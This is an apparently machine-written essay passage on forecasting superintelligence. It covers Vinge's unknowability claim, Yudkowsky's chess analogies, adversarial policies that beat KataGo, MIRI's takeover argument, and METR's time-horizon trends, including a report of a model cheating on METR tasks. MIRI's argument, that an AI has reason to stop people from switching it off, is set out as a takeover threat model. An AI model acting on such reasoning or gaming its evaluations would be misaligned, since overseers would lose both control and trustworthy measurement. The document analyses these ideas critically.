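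Damien Sullivan went further than Hanson and proposed that all undamaged human beings and all other thinking creatures can comprehend the same things. A superior mind might find our most advanced theorems obvious, as people may find the number line obvious because their brains have one built in. It would explore new truths faster, but a broad-minded human with enough time could still follow them. Sullivan reasoned that people can act as universal Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any calculation any other computer can, given enough time and memory. The difference between a superintelligence and a person would then resemble the difference between a new computer and an old one, rather than between a computer and a wristwatch.

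Sullivan granted that some ideas might have too many parts for a human mind to hold. He also admitted that he might never know if he was wrong. This is a weakness, since the only counterexample would be an idea that no human could grasp or produce.

Sandberg complained that people ended discussions by announcing that nobody could predict anything after the singularity, as a believer might end an argument by saying "It is the Will of God". Hanson agreed, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who told others off for trying to make predictions. This is a good reason not to start from the claim, though it doesn't show that the claim is false.

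Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He still had an intuition that the strong claim was right, but he put more weight on a milder one, that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He had also come to take seriously a kind of superhuman that people could partly imagine. Its conscious part might be no deeper than a person's, but an enormous unconscious organisation would give it extraordinarily good intuition. He told Sullivan that he did not expect superhumans to work out first causes or calculate with infinite numbers. Vinge said that he, like the fans, enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that if the change came slowly, "it is a matter of life and death that we do so".

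That brought the two men close to agreement. In *Singularity*, a message to the email list, Hanson (1998) accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and found the milder wording hard to object to. But Vinge kept using the strong wording. He told the magazine *Reason* that events after the singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". Ottinger (2011) records in *A Chat with Vernor Vinge* that Vinge still considered the consequences "essentially unknowable" more than a decade after the debate.

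### Whether people can understand anything that has an explanation

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded quantum computing, later gave a fuller argument for something close to Sullivan's position. He was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes the reply from Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch argues that if human brains lack speed or memory, people can make up the difference with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If brains lack something that no machinery could supply, he thinks Rees's claim amounts to saying that the world has no explanation, which is no better than appealing to the supernatural.

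In Patel's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview, Deutsch considered whether an alien brain might have special hardware for a concept people cannot form. He argued that any such hardware would be a kind of computer, so engineers could build an artificial version and connect it to a human brain. He accepted that some calculations would take too long in practice. For example, finding the shortest route through a very large number of cities could take longer than the age of the universe.

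The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that people could expand their memory and speed so easily. He pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults in one survey could not do basic tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. He asked how every human could be able to explain anything if these people could never explain quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, except in cases of brain damage, they lack knowledge or motivation, just as an English speaker who never learns Mandarin is still capable of learning it. Patel thought differences in brain hardware were the simpler explanation, and mentioned that identical twins raised apart get very similar IQ scores. Deutsch replied that some unmeasured feature of how adults treat the children might be responsible.

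Deutsch's argument moves from "humans cannot understand this" to "this has no explanation" without justifying the step. Rees could reply that an explanation exists and that some other mind understands it. To rule this out, Deutsch needs the claim that human brains, with help, can understand anything that any other mind can. One commenter in the online discussion objected that only a computer with infinite memory is truly universal. The commenter argued that people have limited memory and lifespans, so some theories will be too large for them, and that a large enough difference in quantity becomes a difference in kind. Another commenter replied that people can create more memory whenever they need it.

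But extra memory does not always bring understanding. Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was. As a third commenter pointed out, Einstein could take the important results back into his head and reason further with them. A clerk who filled a warehouse with correct calculations without knowing what they were about would have computed an answer but not understood it.

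*The end of science* (2020), a philosophy paper on human cognitive limitations, argues that people can combine mind-extending devices in an open-ended number of ways, so anyone who declares a mystery permanently beyond us should have to show that no possible combination would bring us any closer to solving it. Nobody is likely to show that, but the lack of a proven limit doesn't mean there is no limit. Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?* reports that Rees was still challenging Deutsch's optimism at a later meeting on consciousness.

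This dispute matters less to a forecaster than it seems. Even if Deutsch is right, people can understand a new idea only after somebody has found the explanation and, where necessary, they have extended their own minds. The commenter who discussed Einstein's pencil compared himself with his kindergarten self, who could have learned the rules for manipulating logical symbols but could not have been made to see what group theory, a branch of algebra, implies for the physics of semiconductors. The commenter thought that he might come to understand anything if his brain were gradually improved, but that he still could not come back and explain it to his present self.

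Genewein and colleagues hold a modest version of Vinge's view. They ask whether ASI will cure all kinds of diseases, unlock fusion power or unify general relativity with quantum mechanics, and say these questions "cannot be answered today". Extrapolations from present systems quickly become very uncertain, and theory mostly gives limits too loose to be useful in practice. In Bostrom's terms, they are admitting ignorance, which better evidence could reduce.

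## The view that results can be predicted although methods cannot

Many people who accept that nobody can predict a superintelligence's exact actions still think they can predict some of its results. Yudkowsky has argued for this view since at least 2008, and one of his main examples is Deep Blue. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win because they had written it to look for moves that lead to won games. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes this state of mind, in which someone facing a more capable agent becomes less sure what it will do but more sure of the outcome. Although the term is named after Vinge, the entry rejects the idea that we can know nothing about minds smarter than our own.

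The real match was less one-sided than the example suggests. Deep Blue won by only 3.5 points to 2.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*, an outline of the history of computer chess, and it had lost to Kasparov the year before. The programmers knew its goal, but they could not have been confident that it would beat Kasparov unless it had been a much stronger program.

### The same doubt about moves, opposite expectations

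In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Kasparov plays better than another grandmaster, "Mr. G". An amateur guessing either player's next move can only choose the best move an amateur can see, so the guess is the same for both. Believing that Kasparov is better changes only the amateur's forecast of who will win.

Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't tell at any junction which way the car will turn, but he is confident that it will reach the airport, and would be just as confident if the friend lived on the other side of the city. This kind of forecast is unusual because he can predict the end of the drive but none of the turns. Astronomers, by contrast, predict where a planet will be by working forward from where it is now, which also gives them every position on the way.

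Arbital makes the comparison more exact with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer writes down a probability for every legal move. If there are twenty legal moves and the observer has no idea which is best, each gets 5%. RandomBlue then chooses its move at random with those probabilities. The observer is as unsure about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but expects to beat RandomBlue and lose to Deep Blue.

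A surprising move also has opposite implications depending on which player makes it. If Deep Blue plays a move that looked unlikely, the observer should expect to do worse, because the program compared that move with the obvious one and rated it higher. If RandomBlue plays the same move, the lottery has probably landed on a bad one. Deep Blue's choices, unlike RandomBlue's, depend on which moves are good, and the observer's probabilities do not contain that information. Someone who could calculate every line of play to the end would not need two separate forecasts.

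A predictable result is not always a sign of intelligence. The ball in a pinball machine takes an unpredictable path but always ends up at the bottom. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that anyone who knew the odds of each bounce could work out that the ball will reach the bottom. Knowing the odds of each of Kasparov's moves would not be enough to predict that he will win, because the observer would also have to know that he is trying to win.

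### Measuring the advantage

Chess players measure skill with the Elo system, which gives each player a rating based on past results. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth a half, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Suppose a world champion rated 2,800 plays a strong club player rated 2,000. D is 800, so the power is −2, 10^(−2) is 0.01, and the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Over a hundred games the champion should lose about one point. This forecast uses only the difference in ratings, with no information about openings or tactics. We can also use the formula to work back from a score to a rating difference. Deep Blue's 3.5 points out of six correspond to a lead of only about 58 rating points, and six games are too few to establish even that.

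The formula gives each player a single number, so it assumes that a player who beats a strong opponent will also beat the players that opponent beats. It also requires results from earlier games, which don't exist for a superintelligence that nobody has built.

Yudkowsky wanted a measure that would work outside games. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he proposes ranking all the possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, then counting how many are at least as good as the one it reached. When every outcome is equally likely to happen by chance, the formula is:

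bits of optimization = log₂(all possible outcomes / outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

Suppose the drive to the airport has ten junctions, and the car can turn left or right at each. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible routes. If only one reaches the airport in time, a driver who takes it has achieved log₂(1,024), or 10 bits. If four routes do, one in 256 works, and the driver has achieved log₂(256), or 8 bits. Each extra bit means that half as large a share of the possible routes would succeed. A one-in-a-million result is about 20 bits, and a one-in-a-trillion result is about 40.

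To use this measure, an observer has to know what the agent wants and how to count the outcomes. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate the figure exactly for most real problems. One commenter objected that wealth and power also help people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with bits in a single domain. The essay defines intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains.

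Another objection was that the measure ignores how many attempts a system makes. In *How to measure optimisation power*, a later discussion, one participant answered that the measure already accounts for attempts, because a machine that spends all its time calculating achieves nothing. This only partly answers the objection, because two machines that reach the same result get the same number of bits, even if one took a second and the other a year.

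Bits also measure a result only after it has been reached. To forecast a result, an observer must infer the agent's goals and capability from past results, then assume it will do about as well next time. Yudkowsky adds that an explanation in terms of goals should be useful enough to justify its added complexity. For example, we can describe a coin that always lands heads without saying that it wants to land that way.

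### What the forecast depends on

Yudkowsky can predict that his friend will drive him to the airport because he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight. A friend who was secretly a kidnapper would use the same driving skill to take him somewhere else just as reliably. The programmers of a chess engine know its goal because they chose it.

The agent also needs an advantage in the domain concerned. Kasparov's chess rating is no guide to how well he drives, and some domains leave little room for skill. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* described a range from fair roulette, which intelligence cannot influence, through blackjack, which it can influence slightly, to chess and Go.

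Predicting a result without knowing the method requires rules that cover everything that can happen. Chess ratings predict results between players who make legal moves, but do not account for somebody unplugging the computer. Yudkowsky's forecast that the driver will reach the airport likewise does not account for a closed bridge or a burst tyre.

The stronger player must also have no weakness that an opponent can find and use repeatedly. Good average results do not rule out such a weakness, because ordinary opponents may never play the moves that expose it. Go programs seemed as safe from this problem as any AI system could be.

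### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Go programs kept improving after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. Tseng (2023) recalls in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that Lee called them an "entity that cannot be defeated". In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest program available to the public when the experiments began, learned by playing against itself. It also searches ahead before it moves, and researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines.

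Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs solely to beat KataGo. Each began with a random network and played against frozen copies of KataGo, facing stronger versions as its results improved. It could see how KataGo's network evaluated any position, but not the numbers inside the network.

The first of these opponents won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing, which let the opponent end the game while KataGo was behind on points. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% when it passed. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing until the result was settled, and the opponent lost all of the next 1,000 games.

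Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the repaired program and produced an opponent that won in a different way. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo often detects the danger only one move before the capture. This opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting that they estimate makes KataGo much stronger than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

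By the Elo formula, a score of 97.3% against KataGo, a superhuman program, means a lead of about 620 points. Yet the opponent that achieved this score plays very bad Go. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked as a novice on a public server after more than 2,300 games. No set of Elo ratings can represent these results, because the opponent beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and almost any club player can beat the opponent.

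People can use the ring trick too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, learned it from the program's games and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the same server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. *Human games*, the project's record of these matches, also lists six wins in nine games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program. Tseng calls Pelrine an amateur, but the Financial Times reported that Pelrine was one level below the top amateur ranking. Other people have since beaten several more programs in the same way. Players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the flaw before a machine found it.

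KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions. A later version, using only 32 visits per move, won all 50 test games against the original opponent. But when Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of its games against KataGo playing at 4,096 visits per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. The first extended the developers' training on ring positions. In the second, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the third, the researchers built a new Go program on a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, in case KataGo's older type of network caused the weakness. They then trained new opponents against each resulting program.

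| Repair | Visits per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it to recapture. The other opponents all used rings of various shapes. These rings look similar to a human, but a program that had learned to handle one still lost to the next.

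The repairs did make attacks harder to mount, and a defender that searched more was harder to beat. *Iterated adversarial training*, the project's page on the nine rounds, notes that the opponent with the 81% win rate won only 4% of its games when the defender used 4,096 visits. But when Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits to find the winning move in five positions from games it had lost, it chose a losing move every time.

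Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and they think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a program completely. According to KataGo's training site, the official project was training transformer networks by September 2026. The 78% result suggests that this change alone will not remove the flaw.

KataGo still beats nearly everyone who plays ordinary Go, so strength is still some guide to who will win. But these defeats show that a forecast based on average results can fail completely against an opponent who has found the right weakness. The researchers needed a frozen copy of KataGo that they could play as often as they liked to find this one. People in a conflict with a superintelligence might not have a copy, or the time to study it.

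KataGo also learns nothing during a match, which is why it could lose to the same trick 14 times. A human professional would have become suspicious after two or three losses, and a superintelligence, by definition, should too. But we can't tell from that definition whether a particular system with superhuman test scores is a superintelligence.

### From the chessboard to the world

Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), use this reasoning to predict that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would wipe out humanity. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) compares such a system to Stockfish, the top chess program, which changes its plans whenever an opponent interferes but keeps playing to win. MIRI expects a superintelligence to be just as persistent, because long tasks in an unpredictable world require continually finding ways around obstacles.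 *The Problem* also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a co-author of Wang's on the Go experiments, who calls the world "a larger chess board" on which machines may one day make better moves than people.

Chess programmers choose their program's goal, but MIRI doubts that the developers of a superintelligence could do so reliably. It expects training to produce unpredictable substitutes for the intended goal, as evolution gave people a taste for sweet and fatty food rather than a desire for good nutrition. MIRI therefore has to predict the result without knowing the goal, and it argues as follows:

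1. Resources and control help with almost any goal, and a system that people have switched off cannot pursue its goal.
2. People use resources that the system could use, and they could switch it off or build a rival to it.
3. A system that does not care about people therefore has a reason to get rid of them.
4. It is more capable than they are, so it would win the conflict.

To support the first step, Arbital points out that someone who found an alien machine could recognise its superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry electricity without knowing what the machine was for. MIRI accepts that nobody can predict the details of what a superintelligence would do, but denies that this makes good and bad outcomes equally likely. A lottery ticket will either win or lose, but its chance of winning is not 50%. MIRI also doubts that a superintelligence would keep people alive to trade with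 them, because the stronger side trades only while it gains more from trade than from taking over, just as people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars.

*Chess bots do not have goals*, an online forum post, objects to the comparison with chess. "Trying to win" describes a chess program well only while it is choosing among legal moves. The program doesn't look for more games to win, bait weaker players into mistakes, or react when its opponent makes an illegal move. Many different goals would lead to the same play on the board, but only a few would look like trying to win in the wider world. The post argues that nothing in the program's training selects those few.

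A member of MIRI's staff who had worked on *The Problem* replied that the comparison was meant to show that a machine can beat people at a mental task and pursue one end over many moves, not that a chess program could become dangerous. In the staff member's view, chess programs are safe because they have so few possible actions, not because they lack goals. This is a reasonable defence, but an example of what is possible cannot justify the confidence with which *The Problem* predicts human extinction, so the prediction depends on MIRI's separate argument about goals.

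That argument includes the claim that most possible goals would be very bad for people. As with bits of optimization, "most" depends on how we count the possibilities. Developers do not pick a system's goals at random. If training makes some goals far more likely than others, we learn little from the proportion of all conceivable goals that are bad. MIRI answers that present training methods are much too crude to produce the right goal. This may be true, but it is a claim about engineering, and chess programs provide no evidence for it.

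The world also lacks chess's fixed set of moves. MIRI thinks this makes things worse for people, who could prepare for a hundred kinds of attack and still miss the one that a superintelligence used. Extra options usually favour the side that is better at finding them, but they also make the result depend on things that ratings don't measure, such as accidents and equipment failures. Chess players start with equal forces, whereas people would start with nearly all the power stations and factories. In chess, one player's win is always the other's loss, but in the world that depends on what each side wants, which nobody knows in this case.

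A commenter on the forum version of *The Problem* objected that its argument relies on a very fast takeoff, meaning the rise from roughly human ability to something far greater. If the rise took several years, researchers could study the intermediate systems as Wang and colleagues studied KataGo, searching frozen copies for weaknesses and for signs of the systems' goals. They would still have to work out which findings applied to the next, more capable system. In the Go experiments, a defence that worked against one opponent often failed against the next.

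## The view that abilities can be estimated from below

A forecaster who doesn't know a superintelligence's methods or goals can still estimate the minimum it could do from what human experts and existing machines can already do. Some forecasters imagine a large number of expert-level AIs working together and work out what they could build. Others measure how fast AI systems have been improving and extend the trend.

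### A billion experts

In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Denain and Ho respond to the claim that nobody can model a superintelligence. They ask the reader to imagine a billion AIs, each at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If someone could show that these AIs could build molecular machinery within a few years, it would follow that a billion much smarter AIs could too, even if nobody knew how the smarter ones think.

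The argument gives only a lower bound on a superintelligence's abilities, so a superintelligence might succeed at a task even if the billion experts would fail. Denain and Ho think a negative answer would still be useful, because people could then argue about which extra ability would make success possible.

The lower bound holds only if "smarter" means at least as good at every skill the project needs. KataGo's defeats by a novice-level opponent show that a system can be far stronger on average and still lack an ability that weaker players have.

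Denain and Ho propose a procedure for finding such floors:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely. Their example is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State what the AIs are like. For instance, each might be able to replace a remote worker while running on a single H100, an Nvidia chip. The number of AIs, their speed and the robots or tools they control also matter.
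3. Estimate how long these AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Repeating the third step with different assumptions shows which assumptions matter. If AIs that think a hundred times faster would finish a project only slightly sooner, something other than a shortage of thinking was holding it up. Denain and Ho prefer this method to forecasting economic growth, because even if we knew that world output would rise a hundredfold, we wouldn't know whether anybody could copy a brain into a computer.

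### Rockets, satellites and a dismantled planet

The procedure builds on an older practice called exploratory engineering. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, describe it as working out which techniques are compatible with known physics and plausibly within reach of future scientists. They admit that the first condition is much easier to assess than the second.

The best-known success concerns rockets. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for how fast a rocket can go:

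change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel / mass without fuel)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Escaping the Earth's gravity takes about 11.2 kilometres per second. Liquid hydrogen burned with liquid oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the logarithm must be 11.2/4.4, or 2.55, and the rocket must weigh about 13 times as much with fuel as without it. A rocket with an empty weight of one tonne would need 12 tonnes of fuel, which is difficult but possible. With gunpowder, assuming a generous exhaust speed of 1 kilometre per second, the logarithm must be 11.2. The ratio is then about 73,000, and nobody can build a one-tonne rocket that holds 73,000 tonnes of gunpowder.

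Tsiolkovsky concluded that liquid fuels would be good enough for space travel and gunpowder would not. As Epoch AI points out, this was 41 years before any rocket reached space. His rocket equation leaves out air resistance and gravity during the climb, and it couldn't be used to design pumps or cooling. But his conclusion about liquid fuels has held for every rocket since. His conclusion about gunpowder was narrower than it may have seemed, because chemists later made solid fuels powerful enough to launch satellites.

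The writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed in 1945 that three satellites above the equator could relay radio and telephone signals to nearly the whole world. A satellite orbiting about 36,000 kilometres above the equator takes a day to go round the Earth, so it stays above the same spot. Engineers put a satellite into this orbit about 19 years later. Clarke was right about the orbit, but he imagined space stations with crews, and the real satellites were much smaller and uncrewed.

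Armstrong and Sandberg asked whether humanity could collect most of the Sun's output and use it to launch probes to every galaxy within reach. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does, such as self-reproduction, and automate any task a person can perform.

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and throw the material into space, where factories turn it into more solar collectors. The collectors beam energy back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that the collectors would deliver a third of the energy that reached them, that a tenth of this would go into lifting material, and that each load would take five years to become working collectors. On these assumptions, Mercury would be gone in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving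 in the last four.

*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a later essay, found a problem with those last years. It calculates that if all the Sun's power reached Mercury and turned into heat, the surface would have to be at about 97,000°C to radiate it away, but the most heat-resistant material known melts at around 3,700°C. If the machinery ran at that limit, and as much energy became heat as went into lifting, removing the planet would take about 50 years. At 1,700°C, roughly where rock and iron melt, it would take more than 800 years.

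The plan can probably be rescued, because it uses far more metal than it needs. It spreads half of Mercury into collectors equivalent to iron sheets half a millimetre thick. By the essay's formula, removing only a hundredth of the planet takes about 1.7% of the energy, which the surface could radiate in about 14 years without exceeding 1,700°C. The sheets would then be about five thousandths of a millimetre thick, and Armstrong and Sandberg expected to use even thinner film, held up by struts. The 31-year timetable fails as written, but the critic has not shown that the project is impossible.

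The estimates for the probes are even more sensitive to small assumptions. Each probe has to carry the fuel it needs to slow down on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that stopping a 30-gram payload from half the speed of light takes a 31-tonne nuclear fission rocket, and that stopping it from 80% of the speed of light takes one of 32 million tonnes. They assume the rocket uses 90% of the energy theoretically available from fission. If it used 50%, which they say current reactor designs could exceed, the same equation would give about 3,500 tonnes instead of 31.

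They also considered a payload of 500 tonnes, the size of a self-copying probe that an engineer designed in 1980. The launches would then need up to 11,400 years of the Sun's output, compared with six hours at most for the small payload, but that is still short compared with the age of the universe. The conclusion that a civilisation could spread between galaxies is therefore much more reliable than the "six hours" in the title.

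### Solar power that copies itself

Denain and Ho know of only one public analysis that does exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Damon Binder asks how quickly solar power could multiply if robots and AI did all the work.

The answer depends mainly on the energy payback time, the time a power system takes to produce the energy that went into building it. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. If panels must supply the energy to make new panels, their number cannot grow faster than the payback time allows, however clever the builders are.

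Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because their makers design them to last 25 years outdoors. Binder's panels are designed to last one year. They are plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which machines unroll on the ground and pin down with steel staples. Even with batteries for the night and 1,000 kilometres of power line, the system would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. Once Binder includes the factories and their construction time, the system could double every 16 days at best. Other designs, with longer delays for transport, have doubling times of ten days to a month.

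These figures are speed limits set by energy, and other parts of the economy may be slower. Binder thinks robots and computer chips could be the bottleneck, because their supply chains are much longer and harder to analyse from first principles. The design also needs a type of layered solar cell that nobody makes on a large scale, and a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, a few doublings above the world's present power use, though Binder suggests getting iodine from seawater and designing cells without caesium.

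In earlier parts of the series, Binder used American industrial data to estimate that a fully automated economy could double about once a year with existing methods. According to a note introducing a Forethought podcast on this work, such growth is possible, but the analysis provides very little information about how likely it is. This criticism is fair because Binder assumes plentiful robot labour from the start, and his lower bound cannot be more reliable than that assumption.

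### The failures nobody counts

Denain and Ho concede that they chose Tsiolkovsky and Clarke to illustrate their point, and that the record might look far worse if we could see all the failed attempts. They reply that futurists' forecasts have done better than people think, and that it is easier to show that a technology is possible than to say when it will exist.

A claim that something is possible, with no date attached, can be proved right but hardly ever proved wrong. Armstrong and Sandberg cite NASA's 1980 design for a self-copying factory on the Moon as a reason for confidence. Nobody has built one in the 46 years since, which is longer than the time between Tsiolkovsky's equation and the first rocket in space. This doesn't show that the design was wrong, so nobody counts it as a failure. To get a fair success rate, somebody would have to list proposals before anyone knew how they turned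 out, and set a date for judging them.

The dates matter because claims about superintelligence usually include one. In Denain and Ho's example, the AIs build molecular machinery "within a few years". The examples of Tsiolkovsky and Clarke are evidence that careful people can recognise decades in advance what physics allows, but they provide almost no evidence about how long a billion expert-level AIs would need to build it.

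The two men also needed fewer assumptions. Tsiolkovsky relied on one equation and the properties of fuels that chemists had already studied, while the Mercury plan requires a long series of machines that do not exist. Armstrong and Sandberg answer that most steps have alternatives, so the whole plan need not fail if one step does. The thinner collectors are a good example, but somebody had to notice the heat problem first.

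### From computation to ability

Trends offer another way to estimate a minimum, and they come with dates. Genewein and colleagues start with the growth of effective compute and multiply three annual rates. Each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power as it did a year earlier, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms make a given amount of computation go about three times as far:

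1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold a year because each factor is uncertain. After ten years of such growth, effective compute would be ten billion times as large. Computers could then run ten billion copies of an AI system for every copy they can run today, which is more copies than there are people.

Small changes in the rates make a large difference over time. Some researchers think algorithms improve sixfold a year, not threefold, which would double the annual rate to 22.5 and make the total after five years 32 times as large. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* projects that growth will slow. It estimates that the largest training runs can grow another 10,000-fold before they reach limits such as electricity supply, and that algorithms would improve 1,000-fold over the same period. Together these give a factor of ten million in a decade, a thousandth of ten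 billion.

Genewein and colleagues also calculate that if spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of running a fixed AI task by three quarters each year. A job that uses a billion dollars of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. This is probably the safest forecast of the group, since it concerns only things that AI can already do. It resembles Denain and Ho's floor, except that it is about cheap copies of a known ability rather than an unknown ability.

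Forecasting new abilities is harder, because growth in computation does not determine growth in ability. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows a thousandfold in three years. Over that time, a score that gains ten points with each tenfold increase would rise by 30 points, while output proportional to computation would grow a thousandfold. Genewein and colleagues say that progress at the frontier could follow either pattern or anything in between.

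Developers do have one fairly reliable formula. A scaling law relates the computation used in training, C, to how badly a model predicts text:

error = a × C^(−b)

Researchers find a and b by training small models, then use them to predict a large model's error before training it. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computation multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of 11%. Halving the error would take about a million times as much computation. Genewein and colleagues call scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, although simple versions sometimes break down. But nobody can tell from an 11% fall in prediction error which jobs the model will now be able to do.

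### Benchmarks and the length of tasks

Benchmarks measure ability more directly, but they become less useful as models approach the maximum score. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% two years later. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting their MMLU scores.

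Researchers deal with this by combining benchmarks into one index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assign an ability to each model and a difficulty to each benchmark, choosing the numbers that best fit all the scores. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one let researchers place the two on the same scale, much as chess ratings can compare players who never met. According to the software company MindStudio, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on the index in 2026. An index keeps old benchmarks useful for longer, but it can't reveal abilities that none of its benchmarks test.

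*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an AI system's time horizon. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long each task takes them. The AI system then tries the same tasks, usually six times each. METR fits a curve to the results showing how the system's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

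A two-hour horizon does not mean that a system works alone for two hours, or that it can do any job that takes a person two hours. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can usually check the answers. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could share them out. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data, with 95% confidence ranges for the 50% horizon:

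| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The ranges are wide because METR had too few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR reported on in June 2026, depended on how METR treated cheating. The model's time horizon was 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three estimates reliable.

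In November 2026 METR published results from a new set of tasks, many of them much longer than its earlier ones. In the title of the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that abilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

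That is 3.3 doublings a year, or about tenfold, the same as Genewein and colleagues' figure for effective compute. But *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post from earlier in 2026, puts the growth in task length before 2024 at only about threefold a year, although effective compute had been growing steadily for a decade. The relationship between computation and task length has changed once and could change again, so the current match does not show that one simply grows in proportion to the other.

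There is also doubt about how much the exact horizons mean. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a straight line on METR's chart need not represent steady growth in ability.

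The trend is also weaker where no program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Even a perfect trend of this kind would end before superintelligence. Starting from a 40-hour week in November 2026, tenfold annual growth would reach 80,000 hours, about a whole working life, in early 2030. METR could not extend the trend beyond that point, because its measure is based on how long a person needs to finish a task, and no person could finish a longer one.

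### How the forecasts have done

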